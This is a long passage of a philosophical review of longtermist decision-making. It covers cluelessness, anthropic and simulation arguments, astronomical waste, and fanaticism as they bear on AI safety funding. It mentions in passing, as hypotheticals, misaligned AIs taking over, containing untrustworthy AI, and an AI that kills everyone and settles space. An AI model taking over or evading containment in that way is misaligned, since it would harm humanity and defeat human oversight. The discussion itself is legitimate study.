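A set of probabilities still has to be assigned to outcomes, and we can't list all the possible outcomes for the far future. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) models decisions made under this limitation, called unawareness. It covers outcomes that have never occurred to us and outcomes we can describe only roughly, such as "misaligned AIs take over", which could include futures of very different value.

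DiGiovanni calculates a strategy's expected value under every plausible way of assigning exact values to the rough descriptions. If neither of two strategies has the higher expected value under all of them, we have no justification for ranking the two. One of his test cases is an AI safety project on containing untrustworthy AI systems. The project might prevent a disaster, but it might also make companies complacent or draw people away from more useful work. Whether it does more good than harm depends on which reasonable estimates we use.

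DiGiovanni's 2026 summary, also called *Cluelessness*, reduces the case to three premises:

1. To prefer one act on impartial grounds, we need reason to think that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is rough enough, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding of the consequences across the whole future is that rough.

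If all three are true, we have no impartial reason to prefer any act to any other. Those acts include further research on the question and evidential cooperation in large worlds, which depends on the values of agents nobody has met.

DiGiovanni argues that we can still act on values that don't depend on adding up every consequence, such as honesty and compassion. People who reject the argument should act differently depending on which part they reject. Someone who thinks it is enough to count only the effects we can judge should probably work on near-term problems. Someone who trusts best guesses about everything should include even the strangest considerations. Someone who thinks that cautious steps such as saving money escape the problem should take those steps. This advice helps a person deciding how to live more than it helps a funder with a safety budget, since honesty and compassion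 don't settle whether to pay for containment research or pandemic prevention.

### How well the replies work

Many people reply that we should pick a single probability, because we have to choose something and a single probability always lets us reach an answer. Mogensen discusses a case from the philosopher Adam Elga that supports this reply. One bet pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. A second bet pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. A person with a single credence in the claim, whatever it is, will find at least one of the bets worth taking. Under the maximality rule, a person whose credence runs from 10% to 90% may turn down each bet in turn and miss the certain $5.

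That is a drawback, but Mogensen points out that the alternatives have drawbacks too. For example, a rule that judges each act by its lowest expected value requires extreme pessimism. With a single probability, the answer may depend entirely on the number someone happened to pick. The grant described earlier looks harmful at 45% and worthwhile at 55%, and the evidence doesn't favor either figure. Forecasters can learn which of their hunches to trust in fields where they can check their results, but no one will get that feedback on forecasts about the next billion years.

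Another objection is that imprecise credences permit almost anything, so they hardly seem to provide a theory of rational choice. DiGiovanni can accept that impartial reasons permit almost anything and turn to other values to decide. But imprecise credences may permit less than they seem to. *Results* (Will Aldred and Toby Tremlett, 2026) announced the winners of an essay contest that drew 76 critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Elliott Thornley won first prize for an essay on mixed actions, which are random choices between other options.

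We can see how these help by adding two options to the example and ruling out making no grant. One is an opposite grant that works exactly when the first one backfires, and the other does one unit of harm for certain. Neither grant beats the certain harm at every probability in the range, so the maximality rule permits all three. But tossing a coin to choose between the grants has an expected value of 0 at every probability, which is better than −1, so the certain harm is no longer permitted. This doesn't settle which grant is better, though, and funders usually face that kind of question. Working for a careful AI company and campaigning for a pause in AI development could be opposites of this sort.

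The judges withheld a further prize of up to $50,000. DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges, so the decision is only weak evidence that the argument has no answer.

A more optimistic reply is that the effects we can't foresee cancel out, as they do when someone helps a stranger across a road. This works well for simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni objects that it fails for unawareness, because each newly discovered consideration changes what we should expect of the undiscovered ones and so breaks the symmetry. That isn't convincing by itself, because if we expect discoveries to be as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it, we have no reason to change the estimate now. DiGiovanni's better argument is that people tend to notice the possibilities that interest them, so the ones they have missed may mostly push the estimate in one direction, and we don't know which.

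The hardest objection for DiGiovanni concerns everyday decisions. Greaves notes that choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children also involves good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet few of us are paralysed. DiGiovanni replies that we understand everyday situations much better and have a long record of handling them. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, another contest entry, objects that it isn't clear where that sort of understanding ends.

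AI safety work seems to have some effects we can check and some we can't. A team can find out within weeks whether a monitoring method catches a misbehaving model, but not whether catching the model improves the far future. So a funder who mainly wants to prevent disasters in the next few years has much less reason to feel clueless than one who wants to improve the whole future, even if both pay for the same work.

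### What to do while the ladder is unfinished

Bostrom compares the problem to chess. Players can't calculate every line to the end of the game, so they look some moves ahead and judge the position by rough signs, such as how many pieces each side has and whether the king is safe. He looks for similar signs of whether the world is going well. A good sign must be easy to observe, and we must be fairly sure whether we want more or less of it. For example, we can easily count the people in a room, but we may have no idea whether more would be better.

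In 2014 Bostrom tentatively guessed that we want faster progress on controlling AI and slower progress in computer hardware, because faster computers would bring AI sooner and let people build it with less understanding. In his slides, he put only a question mark beside economic growth.

He also suggests some habits for people who suspect they are partway up a ladder. They should avoid acting hastily, especially in ways they can't undo, such as publishing a result. A small grant is easier to reverse, because the funder can decline to renew it. When a new argument seems to change everything, they should move their estimates less than it seems to require, because another argument may soon reverse its conclusion. They can also put more weight on near-term goals, or on whatever else they care about, until their view of the long term is more stable.

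When we are unsure which moral theory is right, Bostrom recommends imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain, and we do what they agree on. Delegates for a theory with a 10% chance of being right would then get some of what they want without controlling the whole budget, however much would be at stake if the theory were true.

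Finally, he would invest in analysis and in humanity's ability to deliberate wisely, which might mean leaving some decisions to later people. Analysis can help in simple cases. If a study of the grant with a 40% to 75% chance of working raised the bottom of the range to 55%, the expected value would run from +1 to +5, and everyone could agree to make the grant. DiGiovanni would answer that we also can't say whether research and saving do more good than harm for the far future.

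Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) argue in *Heuristics for clueless agents* that it can be rational to follow a good rule of thumb even when we can't tell what the long-run effects will be. DiGiovanni asks why we should expect any such rule to lead to better consequences overall. No rule has a track record for the far future, but one such as "avoid what you can't undo" at least leaves a funder free to change course when a new argument comes up.

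## Anthropic and simulation arguments

Anthropic reasoning relies only on facts that people already know, such as that they are alive in this century rather than a million years from now. Its best-known conclusion is that humanity will probably die out soon.

### The doomsday argument

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra introduces the doomsday argument with a thought experiment. God flips a coin and makes either ten numbered boxes or ten billion, with a person in each. You wake up in one, step outside and see that its number is three. Such a low number would be very unlikely if there were ten billion boxes, so you conclude that there are probably only ten.

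People who defend the doomsday argument treat our birth rank, our place in the order of all human births, like the number on the box. About 100 billion humans have lived so far. Suppose the total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and we put the probability of the smaller total at just 1%, based on everything we know about wars, diseases and technology. Our birth rank, around 100 billion, is possible either way.

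The argument depends on the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), the rule that one should reason as if randomly drawn from the actual observers in some reference class. If the reference class is all humans who ever live, the chance of drawing any particular birth rank is one in 200 billion in the short history and one in 200 trillion in the long one. Our birth rank is therefore a thousand times more likely if the history is short. The odds of a short history against a long one become

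(0.01 × 1,000) : (0.99 × 1) = 10 : 0.99

and the probability of the short history rises from 1% to about 91%.

This weakens the case for longtermism, and positing an even bigger future doesn't help. Under SSA, a future with a thousand times as many people takes a probability penalty a thousand times as large, so the extra people add nothing to the expected value.

The main rival to SSA is the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), the rule that one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers in one's situation exist. The long history contains a thousand times as many people we might be, so under SIA our existence strongly favours it before we consider our birth rank. Our birth rank then counts equally strongly against it, and the two effects cancel.

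| Probability of the short history | Before considering birth rank | After |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1% | 91% |
| SIA | 0.001% | 1% |

Carlsmith writes both rules as ways of updating the prior probability of a possible world:

SSA: P(world) ∝ prior × n / r

SIA: P(world) ∝ prior × n

Here n is the number of observers in that world who have exactly our evidence, and r is the number in the reference class, which includes people we know we are not. Only one person in each history has our birth rank, so n is the same for both, and SIA leaves the 1% unchanged.

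SIA may not defeat every argument of this type. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen 2019) examines one that starts from our importance instead of our birth rank. It seems very unlikely in advance that we would be among the most important people who will ever live. But we seem to live at a turning point, and if humanity has a long future, we may well be among them. So perhaps we should be more confident that humanity won't outlast the present era. Mogensen argues that this version avoids the crucial flaw in the original, though he also sees a way to resist its conclusion.

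### What is wrong with each rule

The best-known objection to SIA is the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. Physicists have narrowed cosmology down to two theories, one implying a universe with a trillion observers and the other a universe with a trillion trillion. The evidence is evenly balanced, and a cheap experiment would settle the matter. The philosopher says the experiment is unnecessary because, under SIA, the theory with a trillion times as many observers is a trillion times more likely to be true. If the physicists run it anyway and the result favours the smaller universe by a million to one, the philosopher should still favour the larger one by a million to one.

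This gets worse if the universe could be infinite, because under SIA anyone who sees even the slightest chance that it contains infinitely many people like them should become certain that it does, whatever astronomers find. Cotra goes further in the interview, pointing out that some possible universes consist almost entirely of copies of the two speakers having that same conversation, and that SIA seems to imply they are in one of those.

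Carlsmith defends SIA anyway, mainly by arguing that SSA is worse. He points out that SSA is just as presumptuous. Suppose two cosmological theories both put Earth at the centre of a sphere of inhabited space and differ only in how big the sphere is. Everyone else in the sphere can tell that they are not at the centre. Under SIA, the other inhabitants make no difference, because we know we are none of them. We should therefore wait for an experiment to decide between the theories. Under SSA, we should be nearly certain that the sphere is small, because in a large one we would probably have found ourselves somewhere else.

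SSA also has bizarre implications for events that haven't happened yet. Carlsmith imagines someone, alone in the universe, who sees a boulder rolling towards a puppy. They have a button that creates a trillion people, and they resolve to press it if the boulder hits the puppy but not if it swerves. Suppose the chance of a swerve is one in a billion. Under SSA, this person would be extremely unlikely to be the first if a trillion more were about to exist, so they should now be about 99.9% confident that the boulder will swerve, even though their resolution surely can't move it.

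Another problem is that nobody has a principled way to choose the reference class. If the long future will consist of digital minds and these don't belong in the class, the doomsday argument fails. Including only people who have exactly our evidence prevents us from learning things we obviously should. Suppose God makes ten people and flips a coin, giving a red jacket to one of them if it lands heads and to all of them if it lands tails. Someone who sees that their jacket is red should think tails ten times more likely than heads. With the narrow class they would stay at 50%, because everyone in the class has a red jacket either way. SIA gives the right answer here without any reference class.

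Carlsmith concludes that the presumptuous philosopher is "a bullet we should consider biting". He adds that nobody should be certain of SIA, so a sensible person would be less confident than the philosopher. Someone with 90% credence in SIA and 10% in SSA might end up about 90% confident in the bigger universe, rather than giving it odds of a trillion to one.

This is a good case against SSA, but a weaker reason to act on SIA. Carlsmith accepts that infinite numbers of observers cause serious trouble for SIA, and somewhat less for SSA. Cosmologists don't know whether the universe is infinite.

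SIA replaces one reason to expect doom with another. We see no sign of aliens, so at least one step between lifeless matter and the settlement of space must be very hard. This step, often called the great filter, may come before or after our stage of development. Suppose that in some region of space, an early filter would let one civilisation reach our stage, while a late filter would let a thousand reach it and then destroy nearly all of them. If the two seemed equally likely at first, SIA would make the late filter 99.9% likely, because a late filter puts a thousand times as many people in our position. Carlsmith credits this argument to Katja Grace. The argument depends on assumptions about how hard each step is.

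### The simulation argument

Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003, begins with an estimate of computing power. A simulation of all human history, detailed enough to fool the people inside it, might take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10⁴² every second, so it could get through the whole of history in a millionth of a second or less. If simulated people can be conscious, Bostrom argues, at least one of these claims is true:

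1. Almost no civilisations at our stage go on to reach technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilisations spend a significant share of their resources on simulating their ancestors.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

If the third claim is true, we almost certainly live in a simulation. In 2008 Bostrom put the chance that we live in one at very roughly 20%.

Carlsmith finds two weaknesses in starting the simulation argument from computing power. First, our evidence about planet-sized computers comes from the same science as our evidence that the stars are real, yet Bostrom's simulations would probably have fake stars to save on computation. It seems odd to rely on one part of that science while doubting the rest. Second, if we live in a simulation, we have never seen the world that contains the computer, so our physics may be no guide to what machines can do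 there.

Carlsmith's stronger version therefore doesn't rely on claims about computers. If all you knew was that you seem to live early in a civilisation's history, and that 999,999 out of every million people with such experiences are simulated, you should be 99.9999% confident that you are simulated. Carlsmith argues that the rest of your evidence shouldn't change this, because simulated people would be about as likely to have evidence of that kind as anyone else. So you should assign at most a one-in-a-million chance to being an unsimulated person in such a world. We should therefore be highly confident that either most people like us are not simulated or we are simulated ourselves.

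It would be natural to reply that most people like us are probably not simulated, and leave it there. But this commits us to more than it seems to. Riley Harris's *Summary* describes a paper by the philosopher Teruji Thomas about how many simulated people we should expect there to be. If we accept Carlsmith's constraint for every possible ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, it follows that

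P(simulated) / P(not simulated) = E(ratio | not simulated)

where the right-hand side is the ratio we should expect if we are not simulated. Suppose that, in that case, we see a 1% chance of a million simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio is then at least 10,000, so the odds are at least 10,000 to 1 that we are simulated.

Thomas concludes that we are almost certainly simulated. Carlsmith replies that we can run the reasoning backwards. Someone who thinks there is at least an even chance that we are not simulated can say that, if we are not, the chance that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by a million to one is no more than one in a million. That is a remarkably confident prediction about what advanced civilisations will do. It could come true because almost none of them survive long enough to run simulations.

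### Helping people now or shaping the far future

If we are in a simulation, our descendants are less likely to fill the galaxy, because the simulators would have to supply all the computation. Tomasik (2016), in *How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism*, uses this to argue for helping people now. In his scenario, a vast future civilisation runs many short-lived simulations of its past, and most copies of us live in them. When we help someone, our copies do the same, so the good deed is repeated many times, but only the unsimulated originals can shape the far future.

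Cotra argues that simulations of our time would limit how much more the future can matter than the present. If the future civilisation uses a fraction f of its resources to simulate our time, the future is worth at most 1/f times as much as the present. If f is 0.1%, the limit is 1,000 times. Without simulations, the ratio might be about 10⁴⁰.

Suppose a grant could either do good worth one millionth of the value of the present or raise the chance of a good far future by one in a billion. The far-future option is 10³⁷ times as good if the ratio is 10⁴⁰, but the two options are equally good if the ratio is 1,000. A donor who doesn't care what their copies do gets much the same answer, because a donor with so many copies is very unlikely to be an original.

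Tomasik's abstract describes the shift towards short-term help as dramatic, while the link post *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* says that simulations "somewhat" increase the relative importance of such help. Both descriptions are defensible. Nearly all of the far future's advantage disappears, but if the grant could raise the chance of a good future by one in a million, it would still do 1,000 times more good that way than through short-term help.

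This argument is hard to rebut by calling simulations of us unlikely. As Cotra points out, a sceptic would need to put the probability near one in 10⁴⁰ to restore the original ratio, and few people can be that sure about anything. A better objection is that the calculation leaves out the simulators' world. Our most important effects might be on that world, for example through how much computing power we use, and we have no idea whether those effects are good or bad. The argument is therefore more a reason to doubt estimates of the far future's importance than a reason to prefer any particular charity.

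### The anthropic shadow

Selection effects might also distort what we learn from the past. Nobody can find evidence that a catastrophe permanently wiped out life on Earth, because nobody would be here to find it. *Anthropic shadow*, a 2010 paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, named this effect. The worry is that survivors always look back on a fairly safe history, so estimates based on it will make asteroids, supervolcanoes or nuclear war look less dangerous than they are. If so, funders who compare these dangers with AI are using estimates that are too low.

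Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that survivors should expect the true rate of potentially deadly events to be higher than the rate in their records. But he argues that survival is itself evidence of a low rate, and that the two effects cancel. A simple model shows how. Let r be the chance of such an event in some past period, and k the chance that the event kills everyone. Then

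P(survival) = 1 − rk

P(no event | survival) = (1 − r) / (1 − rk)

P(survival and no event) = 1 − r

The last line is the product of the other two and does not depend on k. A past without such events is therefore exactly as informative if the events are deadly as if they are harmless.

Suppose k is 90%, and r is either 50% or 10%. Given survival, the chance of a quiet record is 91% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower one, so the record by itself hardly distinguishes them. Proponents of the anthropic shadow have noticed this. But survival is also evidence, because its chance is 55% at the higher rate and 91% at the lower one. The chance of both surviving and having a quiet record is therefore 50% at the higher rate and 90% at the lower one, which favours the lower rate by 1.8 to 1.

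In *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, Jessica Taylor uses a Cold War example to test the objection that survival can't be evidence, since we could never have observed anything else. The example starts with even odds between a high risk of extinction in a nuclear war, which gives humanity a 1% chance of survival, and a low risk, which gives it a 90% chance. Ruling out the worlds that don't fit our being alive after the Cold War leaves odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the low risk, so the probability of the high risk falls from 50% to 1.1%. Treating ourselves as a random sample of observers doesn't change this result, because half the observers in each remaining world live after the Cold War.

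The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives the same answer here. Suppose one universe has 100 high-risk planets, of which one survives on average, and 100 low-risk planets, of which 90 do. Survivors should bet that their planet was at low risk. SIA and the self-sampling assumption (SSA) disagree about the doomsday argument, but neither supports the anthropic shadow in this case.

Rose (2024) shared Thomas's paper on a forum for effective altruists in the post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, and one reader replied that it had significantly changed their view and was even a relief. There is no sign that any funder had been relying on the anthropic shadow or changed its budget after reading the paper.

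### Attempts to apply the arguments to AI

One old argument for thinking human-level AI is feasible is that a blind process, evolution, produced human intelligence, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. In 2012 Carl Shulman and Bostrom examined a problem with this argument. Anyone who considers it will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely it evolves elsewhere.

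Thomas's and Taylor's replies to the anthropic shadow don't fully solve this. People were alive during the Cold War whether or not anyone survived it, but a planet where intelligence never evolves has no observers. In a big enough universe, intelligence will evolve somewhere even if the chance per planet is one in 10²⁰. Under SSA, we can therefore infer little about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve from the fact that it evolved here. The argument still works under SIA, because there are far more observers in our position if intelligence evolves easily.

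Shulman also looked for evidence that selection effects might not bias. Octopuses, crows and elephants are fairly clever, and the last ancestor they all share with us was something like a flatworm. We could have existed even if octopuses were stupid, so their intelligence suggests that this level of intelligence evolves easily from such an ancestor. But the last step to human intelligence may still have been very hard. The ancestor's nervous system may also have been unusually easy to build on, which could be why we find ourselves descended from it.

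Even if evolution shows that AI is possible, AI could still be far off. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* cites Bostrom and Shulman's estimate that computers would need more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's law to match all the computation that went into evolving intelligence. Forecasters, including Cotra, later used evolution as an upper limit on the computation AI might need, but their forecasts mostly omitted the selection effect. So the 2012 analysis clarified the argument without changing the forecasts much. Progress in building AI has since become much better evidence of how hard AI is to build.

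Lukas Finnveden estimated how much of the space within our reach would be settled by other civilisations if humanity did not settle it. Anthropic reasoning affects this estimate because the self-indication assumption (SIA) favours a universe with many civilisations at our stage, while the absence of visible aliens limits how many can be nearby.

Suppose others would settle a fraction s of that space and do v times as much good with it as we would. Saving humanity's future is then worth 1 − sv of what it would be worth if the space would otherwise stay empty. If s is 90% and v is 50%, that comes to 55%. The estimate could also affect which risks look worst. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave the space for others, but an AI that killed everyone might settle it first. A high s would therefore strengthen the case for AI safety relative to pandemic prevention, provided the other civilisations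 would use the space better than the AI. There doesn't seem to be any public record of a funder or researcher changing priorities because of Finnveden's estimate.

The anthropic shadow has led to at least one forecast about AI. In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (2025), the blogger akarlin argued that we should take seriously the chance that a catastrophe before the early 2030s will delay advanced AI by years or decades without killing everyone. The post's most likely candidates were an AI-linked bioterrorist attack and a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. The reasoning is that observers alive later will mostly be in worlds where something stopped AI from killing them. But we don't yet know whether we will survive that long, so we can't use our survival as evidence now. Bioterrorism and war are worth worrying about regardless of this argument, and there is no sign that the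 forecast changed anyone's plans.

Simulation arguments have had a small effect on what people study. Preston Greene warns that creating simulations, or running physics experiments to find out whether we live in one, might lead the simulators to shut us down. No laboratory is known to have cancelled an experiment for this reason. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) gathered the scattered research on how simulation technology could cause or help prevent catastrophes, hoping that more people would work on it.

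Cotra's study for Open Philanthropy came closest to affecting a budget. The foundation wanted to know how much weight to give longtermism, which depends partly on how big the future could be. Cotra first looked into whether people could settle other star systems. Sending biological humans looked doubtful, but small spacecraft carrying computers looked much more feasible. Interviewing Cotra, Wiblin suggested that a roughly even chance of success would only halve the expected size of the future. The doomsday and simulation arguments could shrink it by many orders of magnitude.

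Cotra abandoned the project without publishing it because they decided that reaching firm conclusions would take far too much work. The project made Cotra less enthusiastic about the astronomical waste argument, but they still expected to spend most of their effort on existential risk, and the foundation is not known to have changed its budget as a result. Cotra did finish a long report on when transformative AI might arrive, which seemed the most urgent of the empirical questions that could affect the budget.

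Wiblin had also given up on these arguments, mainly because he couldn't see what to do differently if they were right, and less because they were strange. Cotra could imagine one way they might matter for AI. If someone is simulating us for a purpose, perhaps we should use AI to work out what they want, and worry less about whether the AI shares our goals. By Cotra's count, about two people were working on such questions at the time, and Cotra was interested in funding more.

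## Infinite ethics and small chances of enormous value

Cotra tried to estimate the size of the future because the case for longtermism depends on it. If enough people might live after us, a tiny increase in the chance that they ever exist can outweigh anything a funder could do for people alive today. Bostrom gave an early and influential version of this argument in a short paper. Multiplying value by probability in this way also favours bets that will almost certainly lose, and it gives no answer if the value at stake could be infinite.

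### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars. With very advanced technology, each star might power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. If computers can run human minds, the number of people alive at one time could be

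10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer per second. Bostrom also gives a figure for readers who doubt that we will ever run minds on computers. With ten billion biological humans around each star, 10²³ people would be alive at a time, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

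Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers look like a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing we do is likely to change the date of settlement by more than a few decades. If a settled supercluster would last a billion years, raising the probability of settlement by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of it. Bostrom therefore advises utilitarians to minimise existential risk, and later writers have mostly followed that emphasis. The reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that they tend to use the phrase for the loss if expansion fails, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay.

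The argument works on any view, utilitarian or not, that gives substantial weight to extra good lives, regardless of how many already exist or how late they come. It is much weaker for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, extinction in 2003 would have deprived six billion people of about 40 years of life each, a loss Bostrom puts in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. They may also have a reason to speed up technological development, because if advanced technology could let people live for billions of years, those alive today will benefit only if it arrives before they die.

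For anyone who does accept the argument, the effect on a budget is drastic. Take the imaginary $100 million programme that removes one hundredth of the risk from power-seeking AI. On Thorstad's estimate of the risk, 0.00002%, it costs more than $6 million per life if only people now alive count. If we count the 10²³ biological people who could live in the supercluster at any one time, it saves

0.01 × 0.0000002 × 10²³ = 2 × 10¹⁴

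or 200 trillion. Even if a surviving humanity has only a one in a million chance of getting that far, the programme saves 200 million people, at 50 cents each. The programme now looks like a bargain whether Thorstad or Carlsmith is right about the risk.

### Money and careers

Carlsmith, who has been involved in effective altruism since about 2013, wrote in 2022 that billions of dollars and thousands of careers were moving towards longtermist causes mainly because of philosophical reasoning. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, which supplied most of the movement's money, expected to recommend giving such causes at least half of its available capital. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours was steering people towards longtermist jobs. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, two of the movement's early leaders, each described in a book how they had shifted their focus to the long-term future.

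This is good evidence that longtermism moved resources, since Carlsmith was an insider, but it is weaker evidence about Bostrom's paper in particular, since other philosophers had developed the argument by then. The paper also gives a reason to reduce existential risk of any kind, including from engineered pandemics, so focusing on AI requires a separate argument that AI accounts for a large part of the total. At Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's forecast about transformative AI helped support that argument.

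Many longtermist projects also look good on near-term grounds, so some of the money might have gone to AI safety anyway. The astronomical waste argument probably made the most difference in the early years, when the funding felt speculative even to funders. A small chance of preventing a disaster is easier to fund if 10²³ lives are at stake than if eight billion are.

### Bets that almost always lose

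Critics see this as the flaw in the argument. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews accused longtermists who focus on existential risk of falling for a "Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to repay you tomorrow. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a quadrillion. He then promises to save a thousand quadrillion lives, so handing over the wallet saves a thousand lives in expectation. If you still refuse, he can raise the offer.

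One reply is that a bigger promise deserves less belief, which may keep the expected value down. But the problem arises even without an untrustworthy mugger. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket good for ten times as many years and only 0.1% less likely to work, and then offers the same terms again.

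| Trades accepted | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap multiplies the expected number of years by 10 × 0.999 = 9.99, so each looks like an excellent deal. But someone who accepts all 50,000 gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

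Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has one of three unattractive implications. A reckless theory ranks even a tiny chance of a prize above any sure good, if the prize is big enough. A timid theory implies that, at some point, we may turn down any increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a slight drop in the chance of winning. The remaining theories imply that a series of improvements need not add up to an improvement. We could repeatedly swap a gamble for a better one, with a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize, and end up with a gamble no better than the first.

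Fanaticism is roughly the same as recklessness. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts it in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022). His main example is a choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One is certain to save a life with bednets. The other studies how to run minds on an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future, and has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson argues that his own intuition, which favours the bednets, is wrong.

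He argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse, since an appeal to expected value alone wouldn't persuade anyone who rejects fanaticism. Suppose we would rather save 100 lives for certain than take a one in a trillion chance of saving any number, however large. If we would take such a chance over saving one life for certain, our choice changes when we multiply every outcome by 100, although the two gambles have the same structure. If we wouldn't give up even the smallest certain benefit for such a chance, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty we must prefer a trivial benefit to an astronomical one merely because the trivial one is very slightly more likely.

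A second argument concerns events that our choices can't affect. The most natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on total value. Suppose the limit is 100, and happy lives in ancient Egypt and distant galaxies have already brought the total to 99.99. Nothing we do can then add more than 0.01, and a choice between two grants might depend on how well the Egyptians lived. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar point about remote galaxies. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines both versions of the argument, and Wilkinson's later *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends his version against objections from Russell and others.

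Wilkinson also cites studies showing that people handle small probabilities badly. Many respondents rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. This shows that people are wrong to ignore a 1% risk, but it is weak evidence that they would be wrong to ignore a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, where nobody could ever check the estimate.

Fanaticism also has logical problems of its own. Imagine that we toss a coin until it lands heads and then save two lives if that takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. The expected number of lives is

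½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which has no limit. The gamble is therefore worth more than any result it could possibly have, so we should always be disappointed by the result. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories in general face problems like this, even if they don't use expected value.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The obvious way to avoid these problems is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. A threshold of one in a million would exclude both the mugger and the exotic computer cases.

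Simple versions of the rule fail because we can divide any outcome into unlikely parts. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of millions of very specific ten-year lives, each with a probability below the threshold. If we ignored them all, we would treat the ten years as worthless. Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version that ignores the most extreme results at each end of the range, except to break ties.

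The main drawback is that chances just above and just below the threshold are treated very differently. Suppose one project has a 1.01 in a million chance of saving a thousand people, and another has a 0.99 in a million chance of saving everyone on Earth. If we ignore chances below one in a million, we have to fund the first project. This holds however large the second project's benefit is, even though the two probabilities differ by only one in 50 million.

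A threshold also works badly when many people each do a little. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends ignoring small chances by arguing that we live only once, so our long shots will never average out. Wilkinson replies that this is much less convincing in ethics, where what matters is the result of everyone's choices. If ten million people each take an independent gamble with a one in ten million chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

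Suppose 10,000 AI safety researchers together reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, or an average of one in a million each. If we ignored probabilities below one in 100,000, every researcher would disregard their own contribution, but a government would take the profession's work seriously. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill suggest that the probabilities may be large enough to take seriously when we judge decisions made by society as a whole. Carlsmith finds this unsatisfying because effective altruists usually ask what an individual should do, and because nobody has a principled way to distinguish fanaticism from reasonable precautions against small risks, such as wearing a seat belt.

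A less demanding option is "permissivism", which lets people choose. According to a summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks fanaticism's critics should adopt this view, on which our preferences have gaps and are neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism. Permissivism avoids some of the difficulties on each side, but a funder still can't use it to decide whether to take a long shot.

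The dispute matters less for AI safety than Matthews's criticism suggests. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, a project that removes one hundredth of it lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 2,000, which is far above any sensible threshold for ignoring small probabilities. The argument for AI safety work needs something like fanaticism only when the risk is as low as Thorstad thinks, or when the project is very unlikely to help.

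### When the total is infinite

In a footnote to his 2003 paper, Bostrom set aside the possibility that our actions affect infinitely many people. The universe may well be infinite, and if so it probably contains infinitely many people, although known physics limits how many of them we can affect. Affecting infinitely many would probably require new science, such as a way to create new universes, or else a decision theory that treats our choices as evidence about distant people's choices.

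Suppose the universe contains infinitely many people, each with a welfare of 1. We raise one person's welfare to 10. The total was infinite before and is still infinite:

∞ + 9 = ∞

If the world already contains infinite amounts of good and bad, helping or killing a billion people doesn't change its total value. Anyone who judges an act by the total value of the resulting world must therefore be indifferent to every finite act of kindness or cruelty. Bostrom named this "infinitarian paralysis" and thought any theory that led to it would have to be repaired or abandoned.

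One repair is to count only the difference an act makes. Helping one person then adds 9 units, whatever is happening elsewhere. Bostrom thought this meant giving up the idea behind utilitarianism, that we should do good because it makes the world better. On the repaired theory, we ought to help even when the total value of the world stays the same. Carlsmith doesn't mind this, since he is content to help people without improving a total.

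He is more worried that the repair doesn't tell us how to compare acts whose effects are themselves infinite. Suppose an act leaves infinitely many people better off by 2 and infinitely many others worse off by 1. What it adds depends on the order in which we count them:

| Order of counting | Running total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
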